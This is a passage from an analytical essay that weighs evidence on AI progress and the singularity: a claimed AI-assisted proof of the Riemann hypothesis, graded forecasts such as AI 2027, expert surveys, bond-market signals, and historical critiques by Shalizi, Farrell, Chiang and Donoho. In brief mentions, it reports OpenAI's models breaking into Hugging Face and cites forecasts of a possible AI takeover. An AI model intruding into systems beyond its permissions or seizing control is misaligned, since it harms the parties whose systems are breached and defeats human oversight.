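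Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The files contain about 239 million bytes, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but people still have to check that the code states the right theorem and adds no extra assumptions. Early checks found that the main statements used Lean's standard definitions, as NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle* reports. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Official recognition will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million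 dollars for a proof, requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, it will show that people working with AI can solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. That would be strong evidence of how capable AI is, but much weaker evidence of how quickly it is improving. A proof, like a benchmark puzzle, succeeds all at once when the available ability exceeds the problem's difficulty, and nobody knew in advance how difficult this problem was for this combination of mathematician and AI.

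Bauschard's best argument about pace is that Claude had produced only a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August, three months before the claimed proof. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not then expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof. Evidently, either the company was surprised or someone found a different method. But there is no similar earlier gap to compare the three months with. Alpöge had also spent years preparing to work on the problem and guided Claude to a promising approach.

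AI may also solve more famous problems simply because companies spend more on them, even if each agent is no better than before. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI reached its answer by the same route that he and Alpöge had been following with the help of AI.

The matrix result is unusual because it improves a number that mathematicians have tracked for decades, so AI Impacts' measure applies to it. Between 1990 and 2024, the best known bound on the exponent fell only from 2.3755 to 2.3713. At that rate, a fall to 2.25 would have taken about a thousand years, so the result is a large discontinuity. But if the trend starts in 1969, when Volker Strassen first improved on the school method, the bound had fallen from 2.81 to 2.37 in 55 years, and the new result equals only about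 15 years of progress. The recent trend is the better baseline because progress had almost stopped, and by that measure AI has already produced at least one very large jump.

However, this is a jump in one theoretical quantity, and a search for discontinuities that begins with the most striking results will find some. The jump also does not necessarily speed up AI research. Bauschard points out that AI systems rely on matrix multiplication, but the exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become arbitrarily large. The methods behind earlier records save work only on matrices far larger than anyone uses in practice. Unless the new method differs in this respect, it will not reduce the computation needed for training.

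Mathematicians could use such results to measure the pace of progress by choosing several hundred open problems in advance and giving each new model the same budget and the same amount of human help. If the share solved rose from 2 to 4 to 8 per cent in successive half-years, ability could still be rising steadily, for the same reason as on ARC-AGI-3. The mathematicians would therefore need problems of widely varying difficulty, including many that no model is likely to solve for years.

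## Forecasts, expert surveys and market prices

Test scores measure what AI has already done, so people turn to forecasters for what comes next. Enough time has now passed to check several well-known forecasts of superhuman machines, in whole or in part.

### Forecasts that have come due

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about the earlier date, which was the easier part of the forecast, and the later one has another four years to run. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can score the forecast. If superhuman intelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, his error would be small if "surprised" meant a 20 per cent chance of a later date, but large if it meant 1 per cent.

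Good was more definite, and wrongly thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists this prediction with the economist Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's expectation of humanlike computers by around 2010. A list of failed predictions can't show how often forecasters are right, but these examples show that eminent researchers have been too early by decades.

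Kurzweil has made far more predictions with dates, and he rates their accuracy higher than outside volunteers do. In 2010 he assessed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, a category that allowed for slight delays, for a score of 86 per cent. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the same material into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. About two-fifths of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". In a 2020 repeat using Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, volunteers rated about a quarter "true" or "weakly true" and more than half "false".

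The volunteers had less at stake than Kurzweil, but many of the predictions say only that a technology will be common or routine, so grading them takes a lot of judgment. His hardware predictions require less. In 2005 he estimated that matching a human brain takes about 10^16 calculations per second, and expected a supercomputer to reach this by 2010 and a $1,000 machine by around 2020. Japan's K computer got there in late 2011, a year late. He was badly wrong about the $1,000 machine. A $700 graphics card from 2020 managed about 3 × 10^13 at standard precision, and even at the lower precision that AI programs use, it fell short by a factor of around a hundred.

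His next important date is 2029, when he expects a computer to pass the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human. Unlike most forecasts of the singularity, this one has rules for judging it that were agreed in advance. Under the terms of his 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, three judges must each interview every candidate for two hours.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

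The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes AI progressing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. It is too early to check that forecast, but the scenario also contains figures for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the group's own assessment of those figures.

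They scored each quantity by how fast it moved compared with the scenario, so 1 means as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. Revenue ran slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The largest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of the year, but it rose only to 74.5 per cent.

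The assessment puts overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but the figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power, which mostly kept pace. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 per cent and the median 84. The assessment averages by category instead, on the grounds that computing power is less informative than direct signs of capability. This choice is reasonable, and it is less flattering to the forecast. The verdict that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace deserves less weight, since these were often vague. One reader pointed out that the scenario has models updated "frequently" without defining the word.

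The AI 2027 scenario was also never quite its authors' central forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland explained that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. But The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that by publication their timelines were already "longer than 2027". Critics who treat 2027 as the group's prediction are therefore a little unfair, although the group encouraged that reading by putting the year in the title.

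### Too fast in 2025, too slow in 2026

Forecasts made only a year or two ahead give a larger sample. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81. They underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that forecasters as a group should not change their views much because of the benchmarks on which their forecasts were too high.

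Later forecasts mostly erred the other way, by underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared results with predictions from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events). Todd's own forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, was 32 per cent by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's. The best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Superforecasters and the general public made the largest errors.

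Todd is not a neutral grader, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and fast progress supports that view. But he includes his own errors. In one, he assumed that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark would be followed by a rise from 10 to 12, when steady progress would have doubled the score again.

In Todd's comparison, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen. Not every prediction fits that pattern. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that grades individual forecasts, gives a rating of "mostly false" to Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It also marks as false a 60 per cent forecast that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. OpenAI claimed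 such a solution nine months after the deadline. According to Todd, the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's proof, that median will have been wrong by almost three decades, far more than the 60 per cent forecast.

The same forecasters were much more accurate about the economy. Most of them expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. The recent record is therefore evidence against the view that AI would stop improving at tests, but it is not comparable evidence that society as a whole will speed up.

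### Do people date the singularity just before their own death?

A popular psychological explanation of these forecasts is that people want to be saved. The writer Kevin Kelly called it the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had both noticed that people seemed to predict that wonderful technologies would arrive just within their own lifetimes. The famous forecasts fit this pattern only roughly. Vinge, born in 1944, would have been 86 in 2030. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, but he expects medicine to keep him alive until then.

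Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 published predictions about AI, made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. When they could establish a predictor's age, they estimated the person's remaining years of life and compared them with the years until AI's predicted arrival. If the law held, the differences would cluster around zero, with AI arriving shortly before death, but they found no such cluster.

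AI Impacts later used the same collection to look at age directly. The law predicts that older people give shorter waits, because a 30-year-old can afford to wait fifty years for the machines and a 70-year-old can't. The correlation between age and predicted wait was close to zero. (AI Impacts also found an error in another part of the 2012 paper, which had compared experts with non-experts.)

These results rule out the law as a strong general tendency, but they are weaker evidence against a slight one. Even if the ages of all 95 predictors were known, a true correlation between about −0.2 and 0.2 could easily produce a result near zero. Particular people could still date the singularity out of fear of death, or people could want it to happen within their lifetime but not care much when. A prediction of twenty years would satisfy that wish for almost anyone under 60. The data end in 2012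 and cover people who published predictions, not the larger audience that believes them.

Fear of death is only one motive that could support the lens reading. Someone who believes that singularity talk expresses worry about work or distrust of companies can accept the null result without changing their mind.

### What experts expect, and how the question changes the answer

AI Impacts runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round and appeared in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the progress described above. They gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the equivalent date was 2061, so the wait until that date fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years.

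Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial site, gives the less familiar date of 2098, by which the researchers saw a 50 per cent chance that every occupation could be automated. That is 56 years after their 50 per cent date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task by 2042, they should also be able to do every job by then. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording probably contribute. Respondents to the occupation question have to think about particular jobs first, which may bring to mind obstacles that the abstract phrase "every task" does not.

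This inconsistency is a serious problem for anyone who quotes either date alone, and it means that a change of wording can move the result more than the last decade of AI progress has. Comparisons between rounds with the same wording are more trustworthy, but the rounds may survey different groups of authors. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers invited authors from two publication venues in 2022 and from six in 2023. The date fell by about twelve years between those rounds, the largest drop in the series. The further fall from 2047 to 2042 came from the same six venues, so a change of venues can't explain it.

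The dates also depend on calculations that readers rarely see. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose that half of the respondents are sure that AI will match people before 2035, and the other half are sure that it won't before 2100. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will have matched people by any given year between 2035 and 2100. Any single "median date" in that range would be arbitrary and would describe nobody's opinion.

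Survey results also depend on who replies. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous round, which had 2,778 respondents. The organisers found that most groups in that round replied at similar rates. This suggests little bias between the groups they could compare, but researchers who think the subject silly may still be less likely to reply. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. These staff know the most about unreleased models, but they also work for firms that benefit from high expectations.

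Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26 per cent of the 103 AI researchers polled by the website Cybernews in October 2026 thought recursive self-improvement already existed. The poll used a looser definition, in which an AI system helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Respondents who focused on the part about helping to create a better version could reasonably say yes. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, while 52 per cent thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

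Two other sets of forecasts cover milestones closer to the singularity debate. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80 per cent chance. Without that assumption, the date would be later. The panel underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to shift its dates earlier. It is unclear by how much, since people can expect high scores and still doubt that the scores mean much. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts for points, has a question on "weakly general" AI, which must pass a set of tests including a Turing test and an old video game. Another question is about AI that can pass a longer Turing test and assemble a model car.

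| Who | When asked | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
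| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

None of these dates is a forecast of the singularity. An AI could meet Metaculus's criteria for general AI in 2032, including assembling a model car, without causing an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts asked researchers in its 2016 survey how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. Of those asked, 29 per cent considered it likely or quite likely, and half considered it unlikely or quite unlikely.

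A paper published in September 2026 addresses the mechanism more directly. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They report that, in some tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Their participation shows that people inside and outside the AI companies take the possibility seriously, but it does not make the extrapolations more reliable, because they were all looking at the same few years of data.

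### The revisions of November 2026

In the last months of 2026, several forecasters moved their dates much closer. The most visible change was in the updates to *AI 2027*, which had at first moved the dates later. A new model in December 2025 put superintelligence in 2034. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would choose over its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly closer. Then, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely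 on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had previously been around 2030.

The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. From METR's figures, the group calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, this had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. This suggests that the model was wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. METR would also not be surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3, in which case AI's contribution would be only about 1.24, a much less startling figure.

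Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion with several simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027 or to 2028. One extended the growth in Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity, and another extended the company's record of how much of its research AI performs. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods rely heavily on information from a single company. If Anthropic was merely catching up with a method that OpenAI had adopted earlier, as nostalgebraist suggested, several of the extrapolations would be too fast for the same reason.

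Others moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. thezvi himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks some people are overreacting, and asks why they needed three people from METR to persuade them of what the companies had been telling them for months. In October, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner had already said that superintelligence could be twelve to eighteen months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*, for the military news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year.

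These forecasters deserve credit for changing their minds in public, but the swings also show how loosely the evidence constrains any date. Within eleven months, the best-documented group of forecasters in the field moved its dates several years later and then back again, and the second move rested largely on one report. A range covering most of the next decade would have needed much less revision. The November forecasts are useful because their dates are near enough to check. If AI companies still need their human researchers at the end of 2028, the people who expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will have been clearly wrong, unless a pause intervened.

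### What interest rates show

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, first circulated in 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation), which they argue should rise if people expect either explosive growth or extinction.

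Someone who expects to be ten times richer in twenty years has little reason to save now, since an extra dollar will mean much less then. Someone who expects to be dead has no reason to save at all. In both cases people save less and want to borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. In a standard simple version of the theory, the rate r for one year satisfies

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g) / (1 − p)

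where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption and p is the chance that nobody will be alive to collect. If impatience is 1 per cent and growth 2 per cent, the rate is about 3 per cent. Growth of 20 per cent would raise it to about 21 per cent. A 10 per cent annual risk of extinction would raise it to more than 14 per cent, even with ordinary growth.

For long bonds, much depends on how confident investors are. The table applies the same assumptions to a bond that pays out after 30 years. In the boom, growth stays at 2 per cent for ten years, then rises to 20 per cent for the next twenty.

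| Chance that investors assign | 30-year real rate if they expect a boom | 30-year real rate if they expect extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 3.0 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 3.8 per cent | 3.8 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5.3 per cent | 5.4 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 10.1 per cent | 11.2 per cent |

We can't infer from the rate whether investors are hopeful or terrified, since the columns are almost the same. A one-in-five chance of the most dramatic growth in history adds less than a percentage point to the rate, which the effects of government deficits and central bank policy could easily mask. In 2025 investors were lending to the American government for 30 years at roughly 2.5 per cent above inflation. This is good evidence that they did not regard a singularity as likely within that period, but not that they gave it no chance.

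One way to separate the effect of AI on markets from other influences is to look at how prices move when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked bonds and corporate bonds all moved a good deal. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. In simple economic theory, this means that investors came to expect less growth or thought an extreme outcome, good or bad, less likely.

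The result is surprising if one sees each release as a step towards the singularity. However, prices respond only to the part of the news that investors did not expect, so an impressive model could still lower yields if they had feared or hoped for more. The theory also treats the population as one average saver. Workers who expect a new model to threaten their jobs may save more, which would push rates down even as they took the technology more seriously. There were also so few major releases, some of them close to other economic news, that a few coincidences could have a large effect.

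Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang found in *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023) that after the release of ChatGPT, shares in firms whose workers' tasks were most exposed to such systems outperformed those of the least exposed firms by about 0.4 percentage points a day. Investors evidently expected AI to be valuable to some companies. That expectation requires higher profits at those firms, but it doesn't require faster growth in the world economy.

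All these prices measure what investors believe, and investors can all be wrong at once. Normally, someone who knows better can profit by betting against them, which corrects the price. For example, someone convinced that a boom is coming can sell long-term bonds and buy them back for less once other investors are convinced too. Someone convinced that extinction is coming profits from the trade only if other investors start to fear it early enough to leave time to spend the money.

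## The historical argument that the break has already happened

In a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the singularity was the industrial revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. (In physics, an event's past light cone contains everything that could have affected it.) He called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but he and the political scientist Henry Farrell have since developed it seriously.

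### Shalizi's six criteria

Shalizi lists six things that people expect of a singularity and says that each has already happened. He gives few examples, but they are easy to find.

He begins with exponential growth in technology, which even geniuses can't extrapolate far ahead. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons extended the growth of British coal consumption to 1961 and got 2.6 billion tons a year, more than ten times what the country actually burned. Jevons knew consumption couldn't reach that level, but he concluded that expensive coal would end British growth, because he saw no adequate substitute. Forty years later, Henry Adams made the opposite mistake by assuming that growth in the use of coal would continue.

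The next two signs of a break are a disorienting change in human life and the end of old limits of space and time. Perhaps a fifth of English people lived in towns in 1750, and more than half did by 1851. News took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamship until 1866, when a telegraph cable cut this to minutes.

The fourth criterion, embracing the fusion of people and machines, is harder to match. Factory workers had to keep pace with their machines, and by 1910 the Italian Futurists were celebrating the union of man and motor. But nobody had joined a brain to a computer, the kind of merger Kurzweil has in mind.

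The last two criteria are the most original. Singularity writers expect vast, inhuman systems that process information and keep expanding. Shalizi answers that people have lived with such systems for generations and call them markets and bureaucracies. In 1870, for example, wheat cost 58 per cent more in Liverpool than in Chicago, but by 1913 it cost only 16 per cent more. Nobody planned this change; millions of farmers, shippers and millers responded to prices, and the market spread to the farmland of whole continents. Shalizi writes that these systems have a "drive" to expand, and avoids the word "purpose" because he doesn't think they are intelligent in the way people are.

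Shalizi also suggests why science fiction puts the singularity in the future. Hegel wrote that the owl of Minerva flies only at dusk, meaning that people understand an age only as it ends. For Shalizi it is still late afternoon, so we only partly understand what has happened to us and imagine it as still to come.

### Does the list fit printing too?

A loose enough list will fit many periods. The spread of printing in Europe, from Gutenberg's press in the 1450s to about 1650, is a fair test because it also transformed how people shared information.

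| Criterion | Printing on a generous reading | Printing on a strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, unpredictable technology | The number of books multiplied many times over | The press itself hardly changed for three centuries |
| Disorienting change | The Reformation, religious wars and a new science | Most people still farmed, and most could not read |
| End of limits of space and time | Readers in distant cities could study identical texts | Books travelled no faster than a horse or a ship |
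| Fusion of people and machines | Scholars relied on books instead of memory | Few people ever touched a press |
| Vast information systems | Publishers, book fairs and censors across the continent | The book trade governed few people's lives |
| Drive to expand | Presses in more than 200 towns by 1500 and in Mexico by 1539 | The same |

Printing meets all six criteria on a generous reading, but only the last and part of the second on a strict one. The industrial revolution meets five on a strict reading, failing only the fusion of people and machines. The list can therefore be used to distinguish the two periods only if we decide beforehand how strictly to apply it, which Shalizi's one-line entries don't specify.

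Shalizi's best reply is that he took the criteria from the people who expect a singularity, so if the list is loose, their idea is loose too. This works well against anyone who describes the singularity only as dizzying, unpredictable change. But he left out the one item that Good and Vinge thought essential, a machine more intelligent than any human. Nineteenth-century machine tools cut the parts for better machine tools, but people designed them all. His argument therefore applies to two of the three ideas that Yudkowsky distinguished, accelerating change and the prediction horizon, but not to the third, the intelligence explosion.

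The end date, 1918, is the weakest part of the argument. World output per person roughly doubled between 1820 and 1913, and it has risen more than fivefold since. Global life expectancy rose by only a few years in the nineteenth century, but by about forty years since then. The world's population has grown from under two billion in 1918 to over eight billion now. The date is defensible for Britain or Germany, because electric power, the telephone, the combustion engine and synthetic fertiliser all existed by then, and the later gains there came mostly from spreading and improving them. But in most of the world the break came later, when these technologies spread.

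### Farrell's slow singularity

In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell drops the end date. He describes the mechanisation of work, electrification, the computer and AI as stages in a single "Slow Singularity" that is more than two centuries old and still going on. It is slow because new machines become useful only after people reorganise their work and institutions around them, and people fight over who should gain and lose.

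Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption, but Farrell thinks their word "normal" describes the process poorly. In its earlier stages, people had to create economics, sociology and political science to understand what was happening to them. He sees no comparable discipline for AI.

He classes language models with markets and bureaucracies as social technologies, which people use to coordinate what they know. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) explains the comparison. The price of wheat reduces thousands of facts about harvests, shipping and demand to one number, which a buyer can act on without knowing those facts. Government statistics do something similar for a population. These summaries are useful because they leave things out, but the omissions can also be dangerous. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched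 a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. A language model summarises an enormous body of writing, so someone who asks it for a job application letter is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi describe AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". They contrast this with prophecies of AGI, in which, they say, the technology resembles an alchemist's solvent that dissolves human institutions and leaves pure progress behind.

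The slow singularity explains the long delay between an invention and its effects, which a dated future break does not. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of the power in American factories until around 1920, largely because owners had to redesign the factories to benefit from them. The slow singularity also explains why people keep thinking the break is close, as Adams did in 1909, von Neumann in 1955 and Vinge in 1993. If they were all living through one long transformation, it is not surprising that each generation felt it was near a turning point. Someone who expects the break in 2029 or 2045 has to treat the earlier predictions as mistakes.

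Farrell also draws attention to old questions. Max Weber feared that bureaucracy and markets would make life uniform, whereas John Stuart Mill thought that trade would expose people to different ways of living. Farrell and colleagues raise the same question about language models, which are most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare. Researchers can check whether people who write with these models produce more similar work. They can also ask who gets paid when a model trained on other people's writing makes money, a version of an old quarrel between authors and publishers.

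The comparison is weak, however, when models act as agents. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that language models were no more intelligent agents than library card catalogues were, and that making them larger would not change this. They accepted that artificial agents are possible in principle, but thought them very far off. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which a card catalogue could not do. One can reply that engineers turned the models into agents by giving them tools and further training, and that large bureaucracies also do things that nobody at the top ordered. That is true, but it implies that a summary of human writing can become a component of something that acts, so any account of AI's effects now has to cover both the summary and the agent built from it.

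### Is the fear really about capitalism?

If the singularity has already happened, we need another explanation for why people still expect one. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) starts from Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI. As it gets better at the job, it decides to cover the whole planet with strawberry fields, and civilisation is in the way. Most people find this absurd, Chiang writes, but technologists find it plausible because they already know start-ups that try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors, whatever the damage. He concludes that when people in Silicon Valley imagine superintelligence, they come up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

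Chiang considers whether the warnings are a trick to distract people from what technology companies do with their data. He thinks they probably aren't, because Mark Zuckerberg had a lot to gain from such a distraction and wasn't worried about AI. He therefore takes the fear to be sincere but misdirected. In a later interview, quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he went further and said that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it. This broader claim fails in at least one major case, because people feared Soviet nuclear weapons as much as American ones.

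The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance between two things is no evidence that one of them is unreal. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but nobody infers that fusion power is impossible. He also showed how easy it is to invent such explanations, even for things that exist, such as black holes. Famous physicists attract money that might have gone to the humanities, so one could claim they imagined black holes, which swallow everything around them, in their own image.

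Alexander adds that Chiang has the history wrong, since the theory came from people like Bostrom at Oxford and Silicon Valley took it up later. The worry predates both. In 1960 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue exactly the purpose people gave it, with results they didn't want. Chiang's explanation therefore doesn't account for the idea's origin, though it may still explain why wealthy founders found it so convincing.

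Several of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only as an illustration. This is a fair defence of most of the essay, but Chiang also states that the fears do not "reflect a real threat", and his psychological account of the fears does not support that claim.

A better reply to the objection is that the origin of a belief, though it can't show that the belief is false, can show that other people should not treat it as evidence. If technologists were 80 per cent likely to voice this fear whether or not the danger was real, hearing them voice it should change nobody's mind. If they were 80 per cent likely to voice it when the danger was real and 40 per cent likely when it was not, someone who had put the danger at 10 per cent should raise that to about 18 per cent. If Chiang is right about the psychology, we should give little weight to the fact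 that Musk or Gates is afraid, but we should still judge their arguments about what a machine would do by the premises.

### Whose interests the story serves

In *Whose Singularity?*, Andrew Davis (2021) argues that the singularity story helps make the business corporation the highest authority over social life. If general AI is bound to arrive through a kind of evolution, nobody needs to ask who chose to build it, or for whom. Davis uses "singularity" in Kurzweil's sense of a merger with machines, and thinks a desire for immortality motivates the idea. He points out that its wealthy supporters never explain who would be allowed to live for ever.

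James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, is harsher than Chiang. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he calls talk of superintelligence a strategy for power. He argues that it turns attention from present harms, such as software that dictates the movements of warehouse workers, to a distant catastrophe that only the AI companies can claim to prevent. In his view, this strategy was exposed in November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his honesty, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and the board lost.

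That episode is good evidence that a company can put money ahead of its stated mission, but weaker evidence that the mission was never sincere. If Anthropic cared only about profit, it would have had little reason to postpone training its next base model by two months, though such a short delay doesn't prove much either.

O'Sullivan says that forecasters have always put human-level AI five to twenty years away, close enough to attract investment but too far off for anyone to be held to account. If so, the wait that researchers expect should stay about the same from one survey to the next. In AI Impacts' surveys, it more than halved between 2016 and 2024, so researchers have not simply kept moving the date back, though they may be wrong about it.

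It is also easy to use an argument about someone's interests against the person making it. Farrell, a political scientist, concludes that the world needs more social science. Chiang writes science fiction and finds science fiction in Silicon Valley, as Alexander noted with some glee. This doesn't refute either of them, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people who would have preferred a different conclusion.

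### Donoho and the story people already knew

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho agrees that something dramatic has happened but thinks people have misnamed it. In the 2010s, machine learning researchers came to combine three practices. They shared data, shared code that others could run immediately, and competed for the best score on a common task. A good idea could then spread through the field in days. Outsiders saw a stream of surprising results and inferred that the AI laboratories had a mysterious new power. Donoho argues that they did so because Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had spent years preparing the public for a singularity, and nobody had spread a rival story as widely.

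Donoho argues for a different singularity, in which the effort of reproducing someone else's computation has dropped almost to zero and the time a field needs to adopt a new method has dropped with it. He notes that a mathematical singularity need not involve infinity. The function |x|, for example, is zero at x = 0 and never jumps, but its slope changes there from −1 to 1. Donoho means a break of this milder kind, after which research moves faster but the world does not end.

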